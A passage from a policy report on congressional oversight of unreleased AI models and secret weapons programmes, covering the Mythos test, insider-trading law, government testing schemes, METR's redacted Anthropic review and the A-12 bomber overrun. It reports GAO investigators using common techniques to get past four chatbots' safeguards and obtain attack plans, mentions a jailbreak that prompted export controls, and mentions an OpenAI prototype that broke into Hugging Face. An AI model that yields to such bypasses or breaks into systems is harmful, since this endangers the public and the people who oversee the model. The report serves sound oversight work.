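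| Question | What was public by the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did a test take place? | Yes, according to Warner and the unnamed official |
| Did Rudd say "broke into"? | Only Warner's word for it |
| How many systems did the testers try, and which ones? | Not disclosed |
| Were they working networks or copies? | Not disclosed |
| How much help did the model have from people and other tools? | Not disclosed |
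| Did anyone fix the flaws? | Not disclosed |

The number of systems tested matters a great deal. Suppose the government has 1,000 classified systems and testers try Mythos on 20. If it breaks into 18, that is 90 per cent of the systems tested but 1.8 per cent of the total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* described the claim as covering nearly every system in the test, while Warner's words seem to cover nearly every system the government has.

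The public also lacks a good comparison with human attackers. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* describes a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team using off-the-shelf equipment got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade the military's command systems. If skilled people could still break into most of the systems in the Mythos test, the main news would be the model's speed; otherwise, the model would have shown a new ability as well.

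Rudd could have settled much of this, but the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press. The agency had good reason not to describe weaknesses in secret networks. Anthropic may not have been allowed to discuss the government's systems, and was in a dispute with the administration over its newest models. The most useful correction therefore came from another anonymous disclosure. The official who made it was free to correct one point and leave the rest unaddressed, and the public could not question that official.

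The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. This independent assessment makes Warner's story more plausible, but it cannot show what happened on American classified networks.

### Whether Warner should have spoken

Warner's disclosure was important to voters and substantially true. Two sources had told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos, but at the hearing Warner said on the record what the model had done to the government's own defences. Congress was debating whether to make testing compulsory, and a real test was better evidence than speculation. His public statement also gave reporters a specific claim to investigate, and 12 days later they had a more accurate version.

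On the other hand, he repeated a dramatic result without the secret details people needed to interpret it. He may also have told foreign intelligence services that American classified systems had flaws worth looking for, though they probably assumed so already. The NSA's head may be more guarded with senators in future, which would hurt the Intelligence Committee more than one useful sentence in a hearing could help it.

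Warner had a stronger case for disclosing the test than for the wording he used. He could have said that an authorised test had found serious flaws in classified systems within hours, and left out "almost all". This would have supported mandatory testing nearly as well and been much harder to turn into a story about a breach. On 21 July he argued for testing again in a Senate speech introducing his Secure AI Development Act. The prepared text, published in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), does not mention Mythos.

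Senator Mark Warner was due to become chairman of the Intelligence Committee by November and wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026) in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*.

### What the law says about trading

A legislator can also profit from a secret without telling anyone, by buying or selling shares before other investors learn it. The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012, or STOCK Act, confirms that the ban on insider trading covers members of Congress and their staff. Some lawyers had doubted this, because the ban generally applies to people who break a duty of trust by trading, and it was unclear whether legislators owed anyone such a duty. Under the Act, they owe it to Congress, the government and the citizens of the United States.

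Members and staff may not trade on *material non-public information* they get through their work. They can also break the law by passing it to someone who trades on it, if they gain from doing so. Courts count a gift of the information to a friend or relative as a gain.

Information is non-public until investors in general can get it. It is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and its likely effect. Suppose an AI company tells a committee that it will probably release a cheap accounting agent next month. If the chance of release is 50 per cent and the release would cut an accounting software firm's share price by 20 per cent, the expected fall is 10 per cent. Courts set no fixed threshold, but most investors would want to know about the planned release. They would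 care much less about a general remark that models are improving quickly.

These tests do not depend on whether a briefing is classified, since an ordinary closed briefing can contain material non-public information and a classified one may contain none.

Members and senior staff must report trades worth more than $1,000 within 30 days of learning of them, and no later than 45 days after the trade. A House member who personally sold shares the day after the Mythos demonstration of 13 May would have had until mid-June to report the sale. The standard fee for a late report is $200, which does little to deter anyone with a large portfolio.

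### The coronavirus briefing of January 2020

On 24 January 2020, health officials including Anthony Fauci privately briefed senators about the new coronavirus. American share prices peaked on 19 February and then fell by about a third in less than five weeks. In March, reporters searching senators' disclosures found several large share sales from before the crash.

Kelly Loeffler of Georgia attended the briefing. Her filings showed that she and her husband, who ran the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, began selling shares that same day. By mid-February they had sold between about $1.3 million and $3.1 million in shares. The forms give ranges instead of exact amounts. Loeffler said outside advisers had made the trades without consulting the couple.

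Richard Burr of North Carolina, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, sold between $628,000 and $1.7 million in shares on 13 February. Six days earlier he had co-written an article assuring the public that the country was well prepared. He said he had based the sales only on public news reports. Dianne Feinstein of California and James Inhofe of Oklahoma also drew scrutiny over sales, but both said they had not attended the briefing or directed the trades.

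The Justice Department closed its inquiries into Loeffler, Feinstein and Inhofe in May 2020. It investigated Burr for longer. FBI agents seized his phone, and he stepped aside as committee chair, but the department closed the case without charges in January 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended its inquiry into him two years later without taking action.

Prosecutors would have had to prove that a senator traded on something learned in private. By late January newspapers were reporting widely on the virus, so an investor with no access to officials could have decided to sell. No public transcript showed what else officials had told the senators. The Speech or Debate Clause can also stop prosecutors from using what a member did or heard as part of legislative work. These obstacles make it hard to convict a guilty legislator, and the lack of a record also makes it hard for an innocent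 one to dispel suspicion.

### Trading on private AI briefings

No legislator or aide is publicly known to have traded on a private briefing from an AI company. This is only modestly reassuring, because most of these briefings have no published attendance list for reporters to compare with trade disclosures.

News about AI can move share prices. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent as investors worried that DeepSeek's cheap model, released a week earlier, would reduce demand for chips. A senator who read about the model and sold Nvidia shares before the fall would have broken no law, because the information was public.

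It can also be hard to tell which way an unreleased capability will move a price. A model that finds software flaws might increase demand for security products or replace some of them. Members who watched Mythos on 13 May already knew from public announcements that it was good at hacking, so they may not have learned anything material from the demonstration alone. A release date, a large order for chips or a serious flaw in a named company's product would be more likely to be material. The NSA went from testing its own systems with Mythos to looking for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. If officials told a senator about a severe, unpatched flaw in Microsoft's systems, selling the company's shares before the news came out could well be illegal.

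The risk of trading on briefings is extending to the developers' own shares. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to go public later that year, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Anthropic filed for an offering that autumn. Once a developer is publicly traded, a private preview of its next model could be material to its own share price as well as to those of its suppliers and competitors. The STOCK Act bars members of Congress from buying shares in an initial public offering on terms not available to the general public, so a company cannot lawfully reward a friendly senator with a special allocation.

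A separate SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars listed companies from giving market-moving information only to investment professionals, or to shareholders who seem likely to trade on it. It does not generally cover briefings to legislators, and it makes an exception for listeners who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. A listed AI company could therefore brief Congress in private, and the duty not to trade would fall on the people briefed. A dated record of who attended and what the company showed them would help investigators trace a suspicious trade, and would help a member who had learned nothing material to demonstrate that.

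## Who can check the company's claims

Legislators who doubt what a company told them in private need to hear from someone else who has examined the model. Few people can examine an unreleased model, because its developer controls access. An outsider's findings are most useful when the company didn't choose the evidence and doesn't control who sees the findings, and when legislators get them in time to act.

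### Testing agreements

The American AI safety institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute announced the agreements but did not publish them. The announcement left unclear how long before a release the testers get a model, who owns their findings, and whether a company can stop them from publishing those findings.

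The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers. The announcement did not give Congress a right to the results, but the institute did publish some of them. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart released a joint report on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tested before its release. Legislators could read these independent findings four weeks after Anthropic launched the model.

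Even this source may no longer be available. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) says that in June 2026 the administration reportedly asked the center to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. Merve Hickok, who runs a research group on AI policy, called this censorship. Legislators could still learn how dangerous a model is from a report that leaves out the method of attack, which officials might prefer if they worry that detailed results help attackers.

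The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies to cooperate, because no British law requires them to submit models for testing. The government has published broad, non-binding memoranda with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the detailed terms for testing particular models. In 2024 the institute said it would keep its methods confidential and publish selected results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell from this how much influence a company has over what counts as proprietary.

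No law requires the institute to send its findings to Parliament either, but its minister answers to Parliament, and committees can ask about its work. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute their models before release, and asked the government to name any that had refused. The committee had no way to check for itself whether the tests had even happened.

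### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump moved much of the American testing work towards the intelligence agencies. His Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a new system within 60 days, consulting the Commerce Department and others. As published by the White House, it works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
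2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. It does not have to ask.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

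Trump's order tells the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" and names no other recipients. The word "Congress" does not appear in the order. Officials do not have to tell legislators how the system is working or when a model crosses the threshold.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be following the order. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the reviews were too short.

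Hickok objected that the order required no unclassified summary for Congress and gave no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on Congress's behalf. She acknowledged a reason for secrecy, since a published test could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker reason to hide how many models the NSA has tested or how many passed the threshold.

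Congress has other rights to information. By law, the president must keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. Lawyers could dispute whether testing a commercial product counts as an intelligence activity. Even if it does, the duty is only to those two committees. The House Homeland Security Committee, which received the Mythos demonstration, would have to ask for the results, and officials could refuse.

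If legislators did get an NSA assessment, it would be better evidence than a company's presentation, because the NSA sets the test and can report a bad score. But the developer decides whether to submit the model. A legislator who hears nothing about a model cannot tell whether it did badly or nobody tested it, which is the same problem that silent companies pose in Dye's theory.

### The export controls of June 2026

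The government can also act without a company's consent. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators described what happened in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

The directive took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. Someone later described it as a narrow jailbreak that bypassed the models' safeguards only in limited circumstances.

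The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for the next 18 days. On 26 June some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely. OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after its own talks with the administration.

Trump's order had ruled out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licensing system, but the Commerce Department did not need those provisions because it already had powers under export law. Companies now had to decide whether to join a voluntary testing system run by a government that had just forced a leading developer to switch off its best models, and they might reasonably conclude that it was safer to cooperate.

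Legislators could check very little of this. They would have needed to know what the jailbreak allowed people to do and whether Anthropic's changes had fixed it. Calling the jailbreak "narrow" does not settle the first question, because a jailbreak that works on only one kind of request can still be serious if the request is for a working cyberattack. The officials and Anthropic knew the answers, but both had reasons to be guarded, since the officials had a drastic decision to defend and Anthropic wanted its products back on the market. If an independent tester had tried the jailbreak before and after the changes and reported to Congress, legislators would not have had to rely on either.

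### The unpublished framework and the senators' letter

On 4 August, three days after Trump's deadline, the White House went through its draft testing framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Outside researchers could not read the draft, although the companies whose models the government would test could comment on it.

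The five senators had sent their letter the day before. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the White House chief of staff. Congress had delegated the power to control exports, they argued, so the executive branch had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used that power. They listed nine subjects on which they wanted answers. Several bear directly on whether anyone outside the government and the companies could check a model:

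- whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and under what legal authority
- how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that made a model too dangerous
- how a company could challenge a decision with technical evidence of its own
- how officials would record any changes they asked a company to make to a model, including changes they requested informally

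Keeping a written record of the government's requests could matter most in the long run. If officials ask for a change by phone and the company makes it, a later investigator may find no sign that the model was ever different. The record would show what worried the government and what the company did about it, even if Congress could not see it until later.

The senators asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format was sensible because they could have shown the main response to any outside expert, and the strict rules on notes and advice would have applied only to the annex. An official who put everything in the annex would also have had to justify keeping a description of an appeals process secret.

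A letter from individual senators has no legal force, and officials could have replied privately. Senator Schiff's office published the questions, so voters can at least compare them with anything the administration says later. In October, two other letter-writers from his party were still questioning the White House about the framework, which it had not published.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the United States had finished its own review. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributed this to a Politico report, which cited a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

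This is a reasonable aim if a new model can find unfixed flaws in American networks. But the British institute had given the public an independent view of Mythos, which American legislators could read without a security clearance. If the institute gets a model late, it has less time to test it before release, and a legislator who wants to know about the model in the month of release may have only the company and a silent American agency to ask.

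### METR's work at Anthropic

A company can also give an outside group access and let it publish its findings. Anthropic did this with METR, the non-profit whose president testified to the Senate about OpenAI's runaway agents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it could not publish everything relevant to its models' safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it did and to publish their conclusions.

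METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

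How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI matters to legislators because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than Congress can respond. The main published measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

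From everything they had seen, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1) if progress had doubled, and to 2.6 times if it had tripled. It is therefore unclear from the published numbers whether AI alone had doubled Anthropic's pace.

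#### What Anthropic removed

METR's conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on evidence that readers cannot see. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

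METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and how much METR's findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A legislator can therefore see how much of the argument is missing, which they could not do after a private briefing in which an executive left out evidence without saying so.

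Such warnings are informative because METR does not attach the same one to every report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions. A reader can reasonably give more weight to the published evidence in that report than to that in the November one.

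#### Two versions of a risk report

METR also read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

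The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a legislator who read it would have been more confident than Anthropic was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could say this only because it had seen what Anthropic left out of the public version.

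#### How independent the review was

METR was willing to criticise the company. In May 2026 it found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR extensive access a few months later. But METR needs developers' permission to do its reviews, and it may worry that they would deny it access after a very hostile report.

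The company could also turn down individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR had warned in the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A company would find it harder to deceive evaluators who spend eleven weeks inside it, but they can still miss results that nobody mentions.

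In October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers would have much the same access as its own risk assessment staff, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms. They restrict the company more than the terms for the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public. But an evaluator may need details of how models are built to explain a conclusion.

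METR's duty is to report its findings to the public, and it has no special duty to Congress. A committee can invite METR's staff to testify and ask how confident they would be without the hidden evidence. They could answer without revealing what it was.

### The watchdog's covert tests

Congress can have a model tested without the company's permission once the model is on sale. On 18 November 2026 GAO published the results of a covert investigation requested by Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. Investigators tested whether ordinary users could get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a terrorist attack. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four helped.

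The investigators ran the tests in April. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each platform once. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. Each platform produced a plan with targets, timing and methods in less than 12 hours.

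GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks addressed a weakness in the demonstration that House members had seen in April, where a frightening answer might have been wrong. GAO also reported that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

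One run per platform, like a single live demonstration, gives little information about how often any one platform would fail. If all four platforms had the same underlying failure rate, four failures in four runs would rule out rates below about 47 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. That is enough to show that the safeguards did not reliably stop a determined user, but not enough to rank the companies. GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so legislators cannot use the public report to identify the worst. It also withheld details that could help an attacker.

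The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. They may well have, as AI systems can change a lot in seven months. But legislators cannot tell from the April tests whether the same techniques still worked in November. To find out, they would need GAO to retest the techniques.

The companies did not choose the tasks, and they could not prepare because the testing was covert. GAO gave them its findings on request and printed their responses, so legislators could read both sides. The report is already affecting Congress's plans. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Hassan, who was due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, said one of her first hearings would be on the risks of AI.

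GAO's methods had improved since 2024, when it relied on interviews with developers for a report on commercial AI systems. But its investigations are slow, and this one took from December 2025 to October 2026. August Pfluger, a House Republican, asked for another, on malicious uses of AI and how federal agencies respond to them. GAO accepted but told MeriTalk that the work would have to wait until staff were free from other projects.

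GAO also has no general right to enter a private company and test a model before release. Its investigators could test ChatGPT because anyone can use it, but they could not have tested OpenAI's unreleased prototype the same way before it broke into Hugging Face.

### Facts the company did not choose

Of all these arrangements, only GAO's gave legislators facts that no company had helped select, and those facts concerned products that millions of people were already using. For unreleased models, METR's work at Anthropic came closest. Anthropic chose to give METR access and removed much of its evidence, but legislators still learned that the company's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one, which an executive giving a briefing would have had little reason to point out.

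The NSA is potentially the best source, because it can run its own tests on models before their release and the developer cannot edit the results. But Trump did not require the agency to share those results with Congress. A legislator who wants to check a company's private claims about an unreleased model therefore has to persuade an intelligence agency, an evaluator bound by confidentiality or the company itself to help.

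## How Congress learns about secret weapons programmes

Congress has long voted money for aircraft, satellites and weapons that its members may not discuss in public. Members depend on the people running these programmes for most of what they know about them, much as they depend on AI companies for news of unreleased models. Congress has had decades to write rules for this. Investigators of one programme, the Navy's A-12 bomber, later worked out in detail who knew what while Congress was getting good news.

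### Special access programmes

A *special access programme* is a classified programme with tighter controls than its level of secrecy would normally require. Officials must approve each person separately, even those with a Top Secret clearance, and then "read them in" with a security briefing. The intelligence agencies run similar schemes called controlled access programmes, which are described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*.

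The Pentagon admits that some of these programmes exist and hides only their details, but it keeps the existence of others secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, the most sensitive are *waived* programmes, which the defence secretary has exempted from the normal reports to Congress.

Congress set the reporting rules in December 1987, in section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The reports go to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and to the defence subcommittees that handle the money. The rules require the defence secretary to:

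- report by 1 March each year on every special access programme in the budget, with a brief description, its main milestones, what it has cost so far and what it will probably cost
- report by 1 February on each new programme, with the reason for the extra secrecy and a list of existing programmes with similar technology or a similar mission
- notify the committees of a new programme and then wait 30 days before starting it
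- normally give 14 days' notice before changing a programme's classification or making its secrets public

The list of similar programmes is useful because people inside one secret programme may not know that another team is building something similar. But the Pentagon writes all of these reports, and section 119 does not require it to include test results or a second opinion on cost. A note to the section cites a 2016 law that ended the two annual reports after 2021, although the text requiring them is still in the Code. The note does not mention the 30-day rule.

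The defence secretary can leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security, but must then give that information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of legislators who may hear about a waived programme at eight. Most of them are not in the Gang of Eight, the group that hears about covert action.

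Section 119 does not specify whether these eight must receive anything in writing. A federal commission on government secrecy led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported in 1997 that officials briefed the eight on waived programmes only orally. Without a document to consult, a senator would find it hard to notice that the cost estimate had risen since last year.

According to a summary by PolicyRisk, Congress has since barred the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off access that the defence committees already had when a defence law for 2022 took effect.

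### Classified annexes

Congress also has to pay for secret programmes without publishing their budgets. Journalists call this spending the "black budget". *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a guide for legislators, divided it into national intelligence, tactical intelligence and the Pentagon's other special access programmes.

The committees put the details in a *classified annex*, a secret document that accompanies a budget bill. It can set the amount for each programme and attach conditions, such as a test the programme must pass before it gets more money. The public bill may show only a codename or a lump sum. Some laws make an annex's figures binding by referring to them. Agencies usually follow even a non-binding annex because the same committees will decide their budget the next year.

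Members outside the committees can usually arrange to read an annex in a secured room before they vote, but they cannot argue about its contents in open debate or ask an uncleared economist whether the figures make sense. Most of them therefore rely on the judgment of a few colleagues, who in turn rely heavily on the Pentagon.

### What contractors may tell members

Defence companies lobby Congress constantly. They need no permission to discuss jobs, factories or the published budget of a programme that the Pentagon acknowledges, but they can discuss the secret parts only with people whom officials have approved for that programme. They may not even confirm that an unacknowledged programme exists, so a member of Congress who hears a rumour about a secret aircraft can't check it by asking the manufacturer.

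Some people who work on intelligence activities are not government employees. Under the U.S. Code, their secrecy agreements must forbid unauthorised disclosure of classified information but may not bar disclosures to Congress. A separate law protects employees of defence contractors from retaliation if they tell a member of Congress about gross waste or mismanagement. It gives them no new right to disclose classified information, so an engineer on a special access programme would still have to find someone approved to hear it.

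AI companies are much freer than weapons contractors to tell legislators about their work. OpenAI needed no official's approval to tell senators about its unreleased prototype, except for anything the government had classified. When an AI company leaves something out of a briefing, it has usually chosen to, whereas a weapons contractor may truthfully say that the Pentagon will not let it speak.

### The A-12 and its price ceiling

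In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber that would fly from aircraft carriers. It was a special access programme from the beginning. The contract had a target price of $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.8 billion. The government would pay all costs up to the target and 60 per cent of any costs between the target and the ceiling. The companies would pay the rest.

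This contract was meant to protect taxpayers, but it also gave the companies a strong reason to keep their cost estimate below the $4.8 billion ceiling, because the Navy had to reduce its monthly payments to them once the official estimate went over it.

Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, investigated the programme in 1990. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) summarises his report and accepts his account. Beach found that the companies' cost controls had worked well enough to reveal the problem, but that managers at the companies and in the Navy had not acted on the figures.

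The main figure was the *cost performance index*, which is the planned cost of the finished work divided by its actual cost. Suppose a company has a job planned to cost $4 billion. If the work finished so far was planned to cost $1 billion but actually cost $1.25 billion, the index is 1/1.25, or 0.8. At that rate, the whole job will cost $4 billion/0.8, or $5 billion.

If the index for the latest months is only 0.6, work is going worse than the average suggests. The remaining $3 billion of work will then cost 3/0.6, or $5 billion, and the total will be $6.25 billion. Beach found that by the summer or early autumn of 1989, the A-12's managers knew that recent work was going substantially worse than the average. They also knew that their estimate, which was based on the average, was the lowest their cost analyst could give them.

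### What people knew before Congress did

When the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the A-12 would not exceed its price ceiling, three groups of government analysts had already concluded separately that it would.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Expected cost above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst, in a footnote | About $200 million |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million |
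| March 1990 | The Pentagon's contract cost office | At least $1 billion |
| 26 April 1990 | Cheney, testifying to Congress | None |
| End of 1990 | The Navy's A-12 office | $2.7 billion |

The comptroller's staff also predicted a one-year delay. They withdrew their draft after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

The companies also knew of serious technical difficulties from a design review in August 1989, but they did not tell the government how these would affect the cost and schedule. The aircraft was also too heavy. The Navy estimated that weight growth added $8 million to the cost of each A-12 between the 1988 and 1989 budget years, according to GAO's *Navy A-12 Cost and Requirements* (1990). Manufacturing problems and efforts to control the weight delayed the first flight by more than a year. The Navy later said it had briefed senior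 Pentagon officials thoroughly on the weight, so the companies had not hidden everything.

Gary Christle, who ran the contract cost office, made the March 1990 estimate. Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft as the Soviet threat receded, and Betti's deputy wanted an independent look at the costs. Christle first saw the A-12's monthly reports on 26 March. He compared them with reports from earlier aircraft at the same stage and concluded within a day or two that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling.

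Betti heard this on 4 April, and the next day one of his officials mentioned the figure to Cheney. On 13 April Betti telephoned the companies. McDonnell Douglas said the cost would stay below the ceiling. The head of General Dynamics said he still believed this, but later told Beach's team he had thought the contract might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million. On 17 April Betti wrote to Cheney that the A-12 carried some risk. He reported what the companies had told him and left out his staff's conclusion.

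### What Congress heard in April 1990

Congress received two official accounts of the A-12 on consecutive days. On 25 April the Pentagon sent its regular status report, dated December 1989, which listed a requirement for 858 aircraft and a first flight in June 1990. On 26 April Cheney told the House Armed Services Committee that the Navy would buy 620, that the first would fly by early 1991, and that the companies would finish development within the ceiling.

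Cheney probably believed this. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone in Cheney's office had deliberately suppressed Christle's estimate, and thought officials had either missed its importance or dismissed it because the Navy and the companies disagreed. The Navy's conduct looks worse. Wayne Abba, who worked for Christle, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that an admiral suppressed bad cost figures so that they would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

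The companies acknowledged being "at or over ceiling" on 25 April, the day before Cheney testified, according to a briefing that the Navy's programme manager gave his superiors in May. The manager later said the first clear admission came on 4 May. Even if the later date is right, the Navy had almost four weeks to correct what Cheney had told Congress before the companies formally announced the overrun.

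On 31 May the Navy ordered the first six production A-12s for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the cost overrun, and that the aircraft would not meet parts of its specification.

Congress's official information remained out of date. The Pentagon's June status report did not reach legislators until 29 October, after both chambers had passed the defence spending bill and gone home. GAO had been reviewing the A-12 programme for Congress since August 1989, but did not publish its report until 31 December 1990, a week before the programme was cancelled.

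Legislators got one useful clue from what the A-12's two contractors reported to investors. General Dynamics had reported a $450 million loss on the aircraft, while McDonnell Douglas had reported none, although the two shared the work and the losses equally. McDonnell Douglas was counting on future savings and on money from claims it had not yet filed. In October, Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, asked the Inspector General to explain the difference. Farrell and Gibbons' theory of talk with two audiences helps explain why the filings were revealing, since the companies risked penalties if they misled investors.

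### How secrecy limited the reviewers

Christle's office routinely checked large defence contracts, but classification had kept it away from the A-12 for more than two years. Betti then cited Christle's inexperience with the programme as a reason to doubt him, calling him "a new kid on the block". Secrecy therefore weakened Christle's warning even after he had gained access, because it had prevented him from building a record on the A-12.

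When a team of Pentagon cost experts visited General Dynamics in Fort Worth in January 1990, security rules required them to leave their notes with the company, which would review and then forward them. The company lost one set and afterwards decided that it had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General thought the company had followed the rules but questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over the work of the people overseeing it.

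Secrecy was only part of the problem. The comptroller's staff and the Navy's analyst had the figures in 1989, but their superiors did not act on them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* blames overoptimistic companies and officials reluctant to challenge their bosses, as well as excessive secrecy. More access would have brought Christle in sooner, but Betti might still have believed the companies over him.

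### The cancellation

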